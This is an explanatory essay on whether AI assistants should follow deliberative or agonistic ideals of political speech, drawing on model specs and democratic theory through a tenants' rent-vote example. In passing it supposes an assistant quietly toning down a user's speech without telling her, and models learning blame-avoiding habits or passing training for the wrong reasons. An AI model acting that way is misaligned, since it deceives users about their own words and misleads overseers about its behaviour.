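# Should AI assistants model deliberative or agonistic political discourse?

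## What is being asked of an AI assistant when the talk turns political?

An AI assistant is a conversational AI system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and does tasks for a user. People mostly use assistants for everyday work like code, homework and letters, but some also ask what a ballot measure would do, try out a political opinion, or want help writing to a councillor. The companies that make assistants have had to decide how to handle these political requests, and they have published much of what they decided. Any such decision rests on some idea of what good political speech is, even if nobody at the company has put it in those terms.

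Political theorists have argued for decades over how citizens should talk about politics. Deliberative democrats hold that citizens should give one another reasons and stay open to changing their minds. Agonists hold that democratic politics is a contest between sides, and that picking a side and fighting for it is a proper use of political speech. An assistant that talks with people of every party cannot easily follow both views, and it is not obvious that it should follow either.

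### How a company sets a default

Every assistant runs on a language model, which a company first trains to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. At that stage the model can continue a party broadcast as readily as a civics textbook. Further training narrows the range. People or other models score candidate answers, and the training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. This produces the assistant's default behaviour, which is what it does when neither the user nor the developer of an application has asked for something else.

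This training aims at a model specification, a document a company publishes to state how its models should behave. The main examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a text written chiefly for human readers, with a small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults, or "overridable starting points". In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write for the model itself and generally prefer cultivating its judgement to giving it rules. One reason is that the effects of training on a narrow rule can spread. A model taught always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this doesn't help the person, may acquire a broader habit of protecting itself from blame. A political rule could plausibly spread the same way. A model trained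 to add the other side's view to everything might come to treat any conviction its user holds as something to correct.

Under OpenAI's scheme, the model can adjust its tone and style from context alone, but only an explicit instruction should make it depart from its defaults of objectivity or truthfulness. OpenAI explains that the stricter rule is meant to make a change of factual stance visible to the person who wanted it. So a user who sounds like a socialist should get the same account of a tax bill as one who sounds like a libertarian, but a user who asks for the socialist case against the bill can have it.

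The latest revision kept that arrangement. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built around five values, so that models could use judgement where their instructions run out. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and that the model may take a side when someone asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts line by line and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also thought the contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character had, if anything, widened.

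Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company shapes Claude's handling of politics. In what it calls character training, Anthropic rewards answers that reflect chosen traits, and it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. It repeats this instruction in the system prompt, a text it places before every conversation on Claude.ai. Developers who build on the same model write their own system prompts, so Claude may handle politics differently in their applications than on Claude.ai.

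None of this guarantees the behaviour. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Spec: training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach something contrary to it, and can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then fail in new situations. Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude. A specification is therefore a better guide to what a company is aiming at than to how its assistant will answer a question about abortion.

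### Why one company's rules matter

Few people think a newspaper's editorial line calls for a theory of democracy, but an assistant's line differs partly in reach. OpenAI told journalists in late 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from the 900 million it announced in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. The slants of three newspapers in one town partly offset one another, whereas a slant in an assistant's default recurs in every conversation where the user doesn't change that default. A user who sees only their own conversation is unlikely to notice it.

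*LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on how language models handle political topics, compares the present moment to the arrival of social media two decades ago, partly because the models behind chatbots are also built into search engines, writing tools and social media sites. The primer also cites monitoring that found companies had changed how their models moderate politically sensitive topics without announcing it. The companies have not settled on one aim. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) adopts political even-handedness, which means treating requests from opposed political sides with equal depth, quality and willingness to help. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead uses the word "objective" and adds that the user stays in control. According to reporting cited in the primer, Google's Gemini has been much less likely to answer questions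 about politicians and elections. A voter who puts the same question to all three may get a balanced answer from one and a refusal from another.

The amount of political talk with AI assistants is easy to exaggerate. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 American adults in mid-October 2026, three weeks before the midterm elections, and only 8 per cent said they were using chatbots for information about those elections, although about half of adults now use chatbots for something. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that most of this small group had looked for information on candidates or issues. Still, 8 per cent of American adults is some twenty million people, and the question left out many other political uses, such as arguing with a chatbot about immigration or having it polish a statement to the school board.

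### Two ideals of political speech

Deliberative democracy is the view that political decisions gain legitimacy from a free exchange of reasons among equals. Jürgen Habermas and John Rawls are the philosophers most closely associated with it. On this view, counting votes settles who wins, but the winners are entitled to bind the losers because the losers heard reasons addressed to them and had a real chance to answer. A good speaker, by this standard, offers reasons their opponents could take seriously and shows some willingness to change position. A shopkeeper at a public meeting about a bus lane might say, "I'll lose parking, and I can't pretend I like it. But the nurses on the early shift have to get to work. If vans can still unload before nine, I could live with this."

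Agonism is the view that conflict between opposed political projects is permanent, and that democracy should give it a legitimate form. Its best-known theorist, Chantal Mouffe, thinks that every consensus leaves somebody out and that talk of reasonable agreement tends to hide who lost. She wants citizens to treat one another as adversaries rather than enemies, fighting each other politically while accepting the other's right to defend a position. At the same meeting, an agonist would rather applaud this speaker: "For thirty years this council has built for people who drive in and left the rest of us standing at the stop. They have every right to defend their car parks, but we intend to beat them in May."

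Both speakers accept that a vote will decide the matter, and neither lies or threatens anyone. The dispute between the two ideals is narrower than one between politeness and abuse, and harder to settle. A deliberative critic would ask what reason the second speaker has given a motorist to agree. Mouffe's sympathisers would ask who drew up the options in the first speaker's compromise, and why the shopkeeper and the nurses are the ones who have to be so accommodating.

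### Four things a user may want

Both ideals describe how citizens should speak to one another, but an AI assistant is not a citizen. It doesn't vote or pay rent, and people present much of what it writes under their own names. What counts as good political speech from an assistant depends on what the user wants, which could be at least four things: information about a dispute, someone to argue with, mediation between people who disagree, or help drafting their own political speech.

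There is a philosophical case for judging different kinds of talk by different norms. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) treats conversation as a cooperative activity with a goal, often unstated, and holds that the standards of good speech depend on that goal. Its three examples of domains with their own ideals are science, democratic debate and creative exchange. The paper also distinguishes utterances by how each should be judged. An assertive, such as "Rents here rose nine per cent last year", represents how things are and is judged by whether it is true. A directive, such as "Fill the council chamber on Thursday", is meant to get the listener to do something. It succeeds if it persuades, and it is a good one if the listener has reason to pursue its aim. Complaining that a directive lacks balance is a little like complaining that it isn't true.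 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore ask when unbiased language is an appropriate goal, which is a better question than whether a given model is biased.

When a user wants information about a political dispute, presenting each side fairly comes close to being part of the request, since an account of the dispute has to include every party. Even so, a fair list of each side's reasons may omit which side has the money, and for an agonist that could be the main fact. The same norm of fairness gets in the way when the user wants an opponent. Someone preparing for a hostile hearing needs to practice against the other case at full strength, without constant concessions. OpenAI has said that AI should let people "explore, debate, and create", and debate in this sense requires somebody to be one-sided. The difficulty is that the assistant would then be trying to persuade the person it is supposed to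 be helping.

Mediation can involve people who are not in the conversation. Askell and colleagues distinguish those whose instructions Claude should act on from third parties, whose interests it should only take into account. This distinction works for most tasks but is awkward for a mediator, because people usually expect a mediator not to be working for one of the parties. Fairness also requires wording in which each party recognises its own position, including the points it has not conceded, which is more demanding than giving each party equal space.

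Drafting raises the opposite problem. The words belong to the user, and the audience generally knows which side they come from, so nobody expects the draft to argue the other side. Anthropic seems to accept something like this. Its election tests include creating campaign content among the legitimate requests that Claude should help with, and generating election misinformation among the harmful ones it should decline. A partisan draft must therefore still be true, even if it isn't balanced. It is less clear how far an assistant should try to calm its user down. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new Model Spec, the model is meant to help users reflect, when appropriate, on choices they might later regret, such as sending an angry email. Most people have sent an email like that and would have welcomed the warning, but in a political speech the anger may be the whole reason for speaking.

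### The organiser and the rent vote

In a hypothetical example, a city council will vote on Thursday on rent control, a legal limit on how much landlords may raise the rent. On Tuesday night, a woman who organises a tenants' association of about four hundred households makes all four requests to an AI assistant. She has told it that she supports the measure.

She first asks the assistant to explain the dispute. It could describe a disagreement about how rent control affects the supply and upkeep of housing, which evidence might narrow, or a clash of interests between owners and renters, which evidence will not remove. Both descriptions can be accurate and fair to each side, but they suggest different next steps for her.

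Then she asks the assistant to argue against her, as a landlord would at the hearing. Suppose it raises an objection she cannot answer, and she starts to waver two days before the vote. The assistant could press the point, as a real opponent would, or remind her that she asked for a rehearsal.

Her third request is for a joint statement with the local landlords' association, whose secretary has said he will look at a draft. Both groups want faster repairs and a quicker way to settle deposit disputes, but they are no closer to agreeing on the limit itself. The assistant has to decide whether the statement should mention that disagreement, and it has heard only her account of what the landlords want.

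Last, she asks for a speech to rouse her members on Wednesday night. She wants it to have a "we" and a "they", and she wants people angry enough to turn up. The assistant could write exactly that. It could write it and mention that the landlords' secretary, who will have her conciliatory draft by then, may hear about the speech. Or it could make the speech a little less angry without telling her.

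The secretary may be making the same four requests that night for the other side. If he uses the same assistant with its default settings, whatever softens her speech will also soften his.

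## What do deliberative theories count as good political speech?

Whether softening a speech improves it depends on what makes a speech good. Deliberative theorists have given unusually exact answers to that question, but they disagree. Some care most about whether the speaker is sincere, others about the kind of reason she gives or how she treats the people she disagrees with. They would therefore give the tenants' organiser different advice about her Wednesday speech.

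### What a speaker owes her opponents

Habermas begins with ordinary talk. If a landlord tells a tenant, "You have to be out by the thirtieth," he implies that the lease ends then, that he has the right to make her go, and that he means what he says. Habermas calls these validity claims to truth, rightness and sincerity. The tenant can challenge any of them by answering that the lease runs until June, that the law gives her two months' notice, or that he only wants to frighten her into paying more. If the landlord wants her to agree, he has to answer with reasons. If he threatens to change the locks instead, he is using words to pressure her rather than convince her, which Habermas calls strategic action.

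For Habermas, a political rule that binds everyone is valid only if everyone it may affect could accept its consequences, including foreseeable bad side effects, and people find out whether they could by arguing. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) lists the conditions that he and like-minded theorists place on such an argument. Any competent person may join in, assert anything and voice their needs, and nobody may coerce them into silence. Speakers justify their claims, consider the common good, respect one another, look for solutions that all could accept, and say what they really want. Habermas knows that no council has ever met these conditions, and he treats them as the far end of a scale on which real debates can be measured.

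In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls sets out public reason, the requirement that citizens justify basic political choices by reasons that others can reasonably be expected to accept. He attaches to it a "duty of civility", a moral rather than legal duty. People arguing about fundamentals should be willing to listen and able to explain how their position rests on values, such as equal liberty, that citizens of different faiths and philosophies can share. The duty has little to do with good manners, so a furious speech can meet it. Even a courteous speech can fail it if scripture is its only ground. Rawls later relaxed the rule so that speakers may argue from their religion at any time, provided that suitable public reasons follow in due course.

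The duty also covers only constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. Rawls says that many laws regulating property, for example, fall outside it. A rent cap may well be one of them, in which case public reason hardly limits what the organiser can say on Wednesday.

Joshua Cohen ties speech more closely to legitimacy. In "Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy" (1989) he argues that a decision is legitimate if free and equal citizens could have reached it by reasoned agreement. Citizens must therefore look for reasons that would persuade the others, and merely wanting something is not such a reason. A tenants' representative who tells the council "My members need cheaper rents" is reporting what tenants want, but could give a landlord a reason he might accept by saying "Nobody should lose their home because the neighbourhood became fashionable". Cohen writes that "ideal deliberation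 aims to arrive at a rationally motivated consensus" (quoted in Steenbergen et al.), though he allows that even ideal participants may fail to reach one and have to vote.

Mouffe chiefly attacks this aim of consensus, but some deliberative democrats reject it too. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, expect people to go on disagreeing about abortion or war however well they argue, because some values are incompatible. They require reciprocity, meaning that if you want to impose a law on me, you owe me reasons that I can understand and could not reasonably reject if I were looking for fair terms of cooperation. Any decision binds us for now and stays open to challenge later. They also ask speakers to practise an "economy of moral disagreement", which means choosing a justification that keeps the distance from opponents small. Their example is a state that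 gives homosexual and heterosexual couples the same legal rights but does not require any church to recognise either kind of union.

Gutmann and Thompson are fairly tolerant of partisan motives. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, supporters and critics of the war suspected each other of rationalising party politics, often with some justification. Gutmann and Thompson argue that it still mattered that the Bush administration gave reasons, because critics could later hold it to what it had said about weapons of mass destruction. Habermas is stricter than they are, because he thinks insincerity spoils the exchange. But their tolerance doesn't extend to deception, since a government that justifies a war with a deceptive reason casts doubt on its respect for its citizens as well as on its case for the war.

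Suppose the organiser plans to tell her members, "On Thursday we're going to beat them." Habermas and Cohen would point out that this gives a landlord no reason to agree. Rawls would probably have no complaint. Gutmann and Thompson could accept the fight over the cap, but would ask why she presents the landlords as opponents on everything when both groups want faster repairs.

### Scoring a speech

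Steenbergen and colleagues created the Discourse Quality Index, a coding scheme that measures how well speeches meet most of these norms. Coders score speeches in seven categories, but only those that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what a public body should or should not do.

Suppose the organiser speaks at Thursday's hearing, after the landlords' association has asked the council to postpone the vote for a year and has argued that a cap would leave no money for repairs. She says:

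"Pass the cap tonight. When rents jump by a fifth, the city's poorest tenants have to leave, and a limit on yearly rises would let them stay. They clean our hospitals and drive our buses, and we should be proud to have them. The landlords want another year to study the question. They've had ten. They say there'll be nothing left for repairs, which is rich coming from people who leave boilers broken all winter. We're done with half-measures."

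| Category | Possible codes | Her code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0–1 | 1 | Nobody interrupts her. |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | 2 | She makes one complete link between the cap and a result: it limits the rises that drive poor tenants out. Two complete links would earn a 3. |
| Content of justification | 0, 1, 2a, 2b | 0 and 2b | She mentions a particular group (0) and appeals to the needs of the worst off (2b), which counts as one form of the common good. A speech can receive both codes. |
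| Respect toward the groups to be helped | 0–2 | 2 | She praises the tenants explicitly. |
| Respect toward others' demands | 0–2 | 0 | She has only scorn for the proposed delay. |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0–3 | 1 | She mentions the repairs argument and disparages the people who make it. |
| Constructive politics | 0–2 | 0 | She offers no compromise. |

A speech like this still does fairly well overall. To give each speech in a February 1998 House of Commons debate on women's issues a single score, Steenbergen and colleagues added up only the level of justification, respect toward the groups to be helped, and a point for any appeal to the common good. The organiser gets 5 out of 6 on this score, while the 56 Commons speeches averaged just under 4. Adding respect for counterarguments gives her 6 out of 9, a little below the average of 6.6 for ten Commons speeches.

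She does well because the combined score omits the two categories in which she gets nothing. Every MP in the debate scored zero for constructive politics, so that category can't be used to compare their speeches. Speeches that scored higher in the other categories tended to score lower on respect toward demands, although only nine speeches could be compared. Steenbergen and colleagues suggest that Britain's competitive party system or the recent change of government may explain this. Whatever the cause, speakers in a real legislature could reason well about the common good while showing their opponents little respect, so the norms that deliberative theorists list together may not occur together in practice.

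Suppose she replaces the jibe about boilers with an offer: "The landlords are right that repairs cost money, so let them add the price of a new boiler to the rent." Her mark for counterarguments rises from 1 to 3, and her mark for constructive politics from 0 to 2. Most deliberative democrats would call this a better speech. But she would also get the 3 for counterarguments if she kept the jibe and merely put "they're right that repairs cost money" in front of it, because one explicit acknowledgement of an argument's value outweighs any number of insulting remarks about it. A company that trained its assistant to write speeches with high marks might get one that adds the polite phrase without making an offer.

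Steenbergen and colleagues left out sincerity, one of Habermas's three validity claims, because a coder can't see what a speaker really wants. Two of them separately coded the whole Commons debate on the remaining categories and agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, though they had designed the scheme themselves. Agreement was lowest on the level of justification, at 73 per cent of speeches. A score also doesn't show whether a speech is good enough, because, as Bächtiger and Lindell point out, researchers have not established thresholds for high and low quality. The index has still been influential. According to Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, V-Dem, an academic project that rates the world's democracies, took its indicators of deliberation from the index.

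### Who finds calm argument easy?

At the same hearing, a tenant who has never spoken in public says, "My son has had asthma since the mould came. Make them fix it." She has made a demand and given a reason, but the coding rules give a conclusion supported only by an illustration a 1, for "inferior justification". A coder may fill in the missing step and give her a 2 if it is beyond reasonable doubt that everyone in the debate understands that step. Her score therefore depends partly on how much the other participants know about living with mould.

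In "Against Deliberation", Sanders (1997) opposes deliberation as a standard for societies where people do not listen to one another as equals. She grants that this "seems irrational", since it means opposing the settlement of disputes by argument. But deliberation rewards a measured manner that comes more easily to people with education and status, and listeners tend to discount some speakers whatever they say. Asking everyone to argue calmly about what they have in common can therefore strengthen those who already dominate. Scudder (2015) attributes to both Sanders and the political theorist Iris Marion Young the objection that a rule admitting only rational argument looks neutral but favours the powerful, including white men, over groups that rely more on emotion or rhetoric. Sanders would rather start from testimony, in which people tell others their own perspectives, with no duty to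 seek common ground.

An AI assistant can now write the tenant three calm paragraphs about damp and respiratory disease, which might get her a better hearing. But it helps her by making her sound like the people the council already listens to, so it doesn't answer Sanders's complaint about the standard.

Young also objects to what deliberative democrats want people to talk about. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of her *Inclusion and Democracy*, she describes the common demand that citizens set aside their local and group loyalties and look for what they share. The Discourse Quality Index reflects this demand to a small degree, since a speaker who mentions a group's interests scores 0, one point lower than a speaker who mentions no interests. Young thinks the others in a discussion need to hear about a group's particular experience.

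Young makes her most radical challenge in "Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy" (2001; Portuguese translation, Young, 2014), where she stages a dialogue between a deliberative democrat and an activist who prefers pickets, boycotts and sit-ins. The activist wants to correct an injustice, not simply push an interest, and he can explain why. He uses slogans and irony because argument alone seldom gets attention. Young suggests that calling him an extremist is often a way of dismissing anyone who questions existing institutions.

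Young's activist first complains that deliberation happens among elites behind closed doors. The deliberative democrat agrees, and may join him outside to protest. He then says that open doors aren't enough, because people need time, transport and knowledge to use a public hearing. She agrees again, but would rather go in and persuade the organisers to remove the obstacles. His next complaint, that deliberation can take place within unjust limits, is harder to answer. A county invites an anti-poverty group to join an advisory board on welfare that includes welfare recipients. After some weeks of discussion, the group refuses because joining would mean endorsing limits it thinks unjust. State and federal law have already fixed who qualifies and how much money there is, so the board can discuss where to put the offices but not whether there should be more of them. Young sees no satisfactory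 reply from those who think deliberation is always the best way to conduct politics in unequal societies.

One of Gutmann and Thompson's own cases offers a partial reply. In the early 1990s Oregon ranked medical treatments for its Medicaid programme, which pays for poor people's health care, largely by cost and benefit, and the list put capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After an outcry, the state held community meetings and revised the list. The meetings were supposed to take the budget as given, but the discussion exposed how unfair it was to ration care only for the poor, and legislators eventually found more money. So deliberation can sometimes change what it was supposed to take as given. Young, who also cites Oregon, reports the criticism that those who attended were mostly white, middle-class and healthy, and Gutmann and Thompson concede that the poor were largely absent.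 It also matters that Oregon's legislators controlled the budget and were part of the process, because the county board meetings in Young's example include nobody with that power.

Young thinks the best response to the disagreement between activists and deliberators is to "affirm them both while recognizing the tension between them" (quoted in Drake 2007, *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*). Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, defends a version of deliberative democracy against the objections of Young's activist and raises some challenges to activism in return.

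### Stories, slogans and the system as a whole

Many deliberative theorists responded by accepting more kinds of speech. Young had proposed three additions: greeting, in which people acknowledge one another as entitled to a hearing before they argue; rhetoric, which fits a message to its audience; and narrative, which includes stories like the tenant's. The theorist John Dryzek accepts all three as long as they do not coerce anyone and can connect a particular case to something general. The tenant's story qualifies if it is also about what landlords in the city owe their tenants. Dryzek's test allows the organiser's anger too. This reply answers much of Sanders's objection about style, but permitting more kinds of speech doesn't ensure that people will listen.

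A bolder reply drops the requirement that each speech be deliberative. It instead judges the deliberative system, the whole network of places where citizens talk politics, by what its parts achieve together, so a one-sided contribution may still serve it. Owen and Smith, in *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn*, trace the idea to Habermas, who separated the informal public sphere, where opinions form, from the institutions that make decisions. Robert Goodin later argued that a party caucus, a parliamentary debate, an election campaign and the bargaining afterwards may each lack some deliberative virtues but display all of them between them, if they come in the right order. In 2012 Jane Mansbridge and seven co-authors drew these ideas together in an essay that Owen and Smith call the movement's manifesto. According to Dean (2019), the systems approach by then predominated among deliberative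 democrats.

This makes the organiser's rally speech easy to defend, because it brings people to the hearing who would otherwise stay at home. The speech need not be fair to the landlords if their secretary also speaks and the council weighs both speeches. Scudder confirms in *Deliberative Democracy, More than Deliberation* that partisanship and protest can count in such a system's favour. The worry is that almost any other political activity can count in its favour too.

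Mansbridge and colleagues do set a limit. In the passage Owen and Smith quote, a good system replaces "suppression, oppression, and thoughtless neglect" with persuasion that raises relevant considerations. The Mansbridge essay appeared in *Deliberative Systems*, which includes seeking truth, establishing mutual respect and including people as equals among a system's functions. If the organiser told the crowd to find out where the wavering councillors live, that would be intimidation, which the theory rules out. If she urged them to shout until the secretary gave up and sat down, that would fail too, because it would keep a side of the case from the council, though a theorist might excuse the same noise outside a meeting that had shut tenants out.

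Lies are a harder case for deliberative theories that judge speech by its effect on the whole system of public debate. Suppose a speaker tells a rally that the landlords have two hundred eviction notices ready to post, and she knows they don't. A local reporter investigates, corrects her, and publishes the first reliable figures on evictions in years. If only the result for the system counts, her lie was a useful contribution, because the city now knows more than it did. A deliberative democrat who wants to condemn the lie has to object to the speech itself, for example because she deceived the people she was asking to act. Habermas's claim to sincerity and Gutmann and Thompson's respect for citizens both provide grounds for that objection.

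The same gap appears at a larger scale. Owen and Smith object that a system could count as deliberative with "little, or even nothing, in the way of actual democratic deliberation between citizens". Hejny and Andersen (2016) similarly think the shift to systems has loosened the deliberative ideal. Mansbridge and colleagues can meet this objection because they want theorists to judge the system as a whole "in addition to" judging its parts independently. But judging the parts limits what the systems approach can do for partisans. The rally speech is now legitimate, and even useful, but it is still poor deliberation. If theorists stop judging the parts, they can rule out threats and silencing but have no dependable objection to lies.

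Judging the whole system also takes knowledge that a speaker seldom has. Whether a one-sided speech does harm depends on who answers it, and the organiser can't be sure that the secretary will get a fair hearing on Wednesday night. An assistant that drafts for the organiser knows even less about the meeting, but its habits are easier to assess. If it tones down every angry draft or adds a concession to every speech, a theorist of deliberative systems would have to count that habit as part of the system.

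## What do agonistic theories and defenders of partisanship count as good political speech?

A theorist of deliberative systems can defend the organiser's rally speech on the grounds that other people will answer it. Agonists don't think the speech needs that defence, because gathering people on one side of a question and naming the opposing side is an ordinary part of democratic politics. Defenders of partisanship would mostly approve of the rally too, but they start from what political parties do, and some accept standards close to those of Rawls and Cohen.

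### Why every agreement leaves something out

Mouffe developed her case for agonism in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) and *On the Political* (2005), and her short paper *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000) sets out its core. She argues that every social arrangement results from power, because some people managed to establish it over the alternatives. It then shapes what its members want and who they take themselves to be. She calls such an arrangement hegemonic, and people who live in one easily mistake it for the natural order of things. For example, a council debating how fast private rents may rise usually takes for granted that private owners will supply most of the housing, even though other people once proposed something else and lost.

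Deliberative democrats accept that real debates fall short of their ideal, but they blame practical obstacles, such as people's reluctance to set aside their own interests. Mouffe thinks the ideal fails in principle, for two reasons. The first is that a discussion has to stop before anyone can act on it, and stopping it is a decision that shuts out other possibilities. She thinks whoever makes that decision should take responsibility for it instead of saying that reason required it.

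Her second reason, which comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that people can argue only if they already agree in practice about a great deal, including how to use words and apply rules. They acquire this agreement by living in a particular way, so no procedure for debate is neutral between ways of life. Mouffe argues that nobody could discuss anything without the particular loyalties and customs that Habermasians think an ideal discussion would remove as interference. She therefore calls a wholly unconstrained discussion among everyone "a conceptual impossibility".

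Mouffe finds support in a quarrel between Rawls and Habermas. Habermas objected that Rawls could not keep his theory clear of philosophical disputes about truth and the nature of persons. Rawls objected that Habermas's supposedly pure procedure had substantive values built into it. Mouffe thinks each was right about the other, and that both failed to separate off a part of politics free of conflicts over values.

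The argument from stopping is the weaker of the two. Any choice excludes options, but it need not exclude people. If ten friends all want Thai food, choosing it over pizza leaves none of them out. To show that political agreements always leave somebody out, Mouffe also needs the premise that citizens hold conflicting values that no argument can rank for all of them. That premise is plausible for abortion or property rights, but much less so for repairing a bridge. Her argument is therefore strongest when applied to the basic shape of a society, which is where she most wants to use it, and weaker as a claim about everything a council does.

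The paradox in her book's title is a conflict of this kind within liberal democracy. Liberals want rights that protect individuals whatever a majority decides, and democrats want the people to govern themselves. Rawls and Habermas each tried to show that the two demands are compatible. Mouffe thinks citizens can only negotiate the tension temporarily and in different ways, and that much of democratic politics consists of doing so.

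### Enemies and adversaries

Mouffe argues that conflict persists when politicians stop giving voters a choice. Some citizens lose interest, and others attach themselves to religious, ethnic or moral identities whose quarrels elections cannot easily handle. In *On the Political* she applies this to Europe after the Cold War, when many centre-left politicians declared the division between left and right out of date. In Austria the two largest parties had governed together since the late 1980s, so Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party could present itself as the only real opposition. When it entered government in 2000, other European governments condemned it in moral terms. Mouffe considers this a poor substitute for a political answer, because calling opponents evil gives voters no reason to prefer something else.

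Austria fits her account well, but a few cases chosen to illustrate a theory can't show that consensus causes extremism. Too little conflict also can't be the only source of the hostility she describes, since Donald Trump won the American presidency in 2016 after years of bitter competition between two parties with very different programmes.

Mouffe uses "the political" for the potential hostility in all human relations, and "politics" for the practices and institutions people use to try to keep order despite it. She argues that there will always be an "us" and a "them", but that democratic politics should lead each side to see the other as adversaries with an unquestioned right to defend their ideas, rather than as enemies. She calls struggle between enemies "antagonism" and struggle between adversaries "agonism".

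Adversaries share an allegiance to liberty and equality, but fight over what these mean and how to put them into practice. Mouffe calls this a "conflictual consensus". The tenants' organiser thinks a woman who fears every letter from her landlord isn't free, while the secretary of the landlords' association thinks an owner isn't free if the council sets his prices. Each can claim to be defending liberty, and both will turn up on Thursday and accept the count. Mouffe also distinguishes adversaries from competitors, who want to take over one another's positions and leave the existing order as it is. Two landlords' candidates who differ only over who should chair the housing committee are competitors.

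Reasons play a limited part in such a struggle. Mouffe compares accepting an adversary's view to a conversion, because it changes a person's political identity as well as their beliefs. Adversaries can compromise, as they would in the joint statement on faster repairs, but she sees such compromises as "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation".

Mouffe also does not treat everyone as an adversary. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, she reserves the category of enemy for people who reject the conflictual consensus itself and so cannot take part in the agonistic struggle. Every democracy has to draw this line somewhere, and Mouffe asks those who draw it to admit that they are making a political decision, not to present it as a demand of morality or reason.

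### Respect for rivals and attention to losers

Other agonists, such as William Connolly and Bonnie Honig, put less weight on hostility. They draw on Nietzsche and Hannah Arendt, and Mouffe finds them too optimistic because they leave open the possibility of a politics fully in harmony with ethics. Paxton, who studies how institutions could put agonism into practice, looks to Mouffe for ways to motivate people to take part and to Connolly for ways to improve relations between citizens in conflict.

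In *Identity\Difference* (1991), Connolly argues that people need others who differ from them in order to have an identity. That need also tempts them to treat the difference as a fault or an evil, because doing so makes their own way of life feel more secure. He recommends agonistic respect, in which people keep fighting for their convictions but admit that they can't prove the foundations of those convictions to everyone who rejects them. The organiser might say, "I think a home matters more than a return on capital. Some people believe owning property is what makes people free, and neither side can prove its view to the other." She concedes nothing on the cap, so Steenbergen and colleagues' coders would find no compromise in the remark, though they might well score it higher for respect.

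Honig, in *Political Theory and the Displacement of Politics* (1993), criticises theorists who write as if people could stop contesting their institutions once these were just. She argues that every settlement produces "remainders", people and ways of living that do not fit it. If the winners ignore these remainders, they come back and disturb the settlement. The conflict over abortion in the United States, for example, continued after it seemed settled. The Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in 1973, opponents organised against it for decades, and the Court ended that right in 2022.

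Honig's approach is uncomfortable for the organiser because it applies even to victories the organiser would welcome. Suppose the rent cap passes but covers only existing leases. The tenants in her association gain, but a nurse who moves to the city next spring gets no protection, and neither does a lodger who never had a lease. Someone who had learned from Honig would bring up the nurse and the lodger even while the association was celebrating. Mouffe's definition of an adversary doesn't require the winners to do this, although her view that every order excludes somebody should lead them to expect such cases.

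### The case for taking a side

Partisanship is a lasting, organised commitment to one side in politics, usually a party and its cause. Political philosophers have mostly disliked it. Nancy Rosenblum, in *On the Side of the Angels* (2008), traces two traditions of hostility. One holds that a healthy society is a unified whole, so any party damages it. The other accepts that societies contain different groups, but blames parties for turning their differences into bitter conflict. Rosenblum sees traces of this hostility in deliberative democrats who favour specially created forums of non-partisan citizens over ordinary political settings.

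Rosenblum's main reply is that parties do more than express existing conflicts. People's interests and opinions are scattered and often vague. A party selects some of them, connects them into a programme and sets that programme against another, which gives citizens something definite to argue about. Rosenblum calls the result "trial by discussion", a phrase she borrows from John Stuart Mill, and she thinks it could not be meaningful if nobody had organised the opposing cases. She criticises voters who pride themselves on their independence, because they choose between options that partisans have worked out but, acting alone, take no responsibility for the organisations that make the choice possible.

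Rosenblum takes the idea of regulated rivalry from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who was an early defender of parties. An opposition that watches the government and hopes to replace it makes revolution less necessary. This demands a good deal of self-restraint, because each party must concede that it is only a part of the country and that it governs provisionally (Rosenblum 2009, *On the Side of Angels symposium*). Partisans in her sense address everyone without claiming to speak for everyone, and they don't secede or revolt when they lose. They closely resemble Mouffe's adversaries, except that Rosenblum values compromise far more than Mouffe does.

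On Rorotoko, a website where authors introduce their books, Rosenblum describes an ethic for partisans with three elements. Partisans should be inclusive, trying to win over as many people as they can. They should tell a comprehensive story about the country that connects particular interests to a general idea of the public good. And they should be willing to compromise, above all with their own allies, since a majority is always a coalition. By this measure the tenants' association isn't engaged in partisanship, because it has only one cause and four hundred households. She would want some party to take up the cap, connect it with wages, transport and taxes, and ask homeowners to vote for the whole programme.

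She tolerates a harsh tone. In *Partisanship in Everyday Life, and as an Organizing Principle of Democracy* (Cato Unbound, 2009), she grants that partisan accusations are often shrill but insists that "rhetorical extremism is not extremism". She is much less tolerant of what she calls charlatan parties, which do not intend to respect an election result or would use a victory to subvert democratic norms. She admits that her account is an ideal. Even in 2009, she thought that American party leaders often seemed to want to destroy each other as legitimate opposition.

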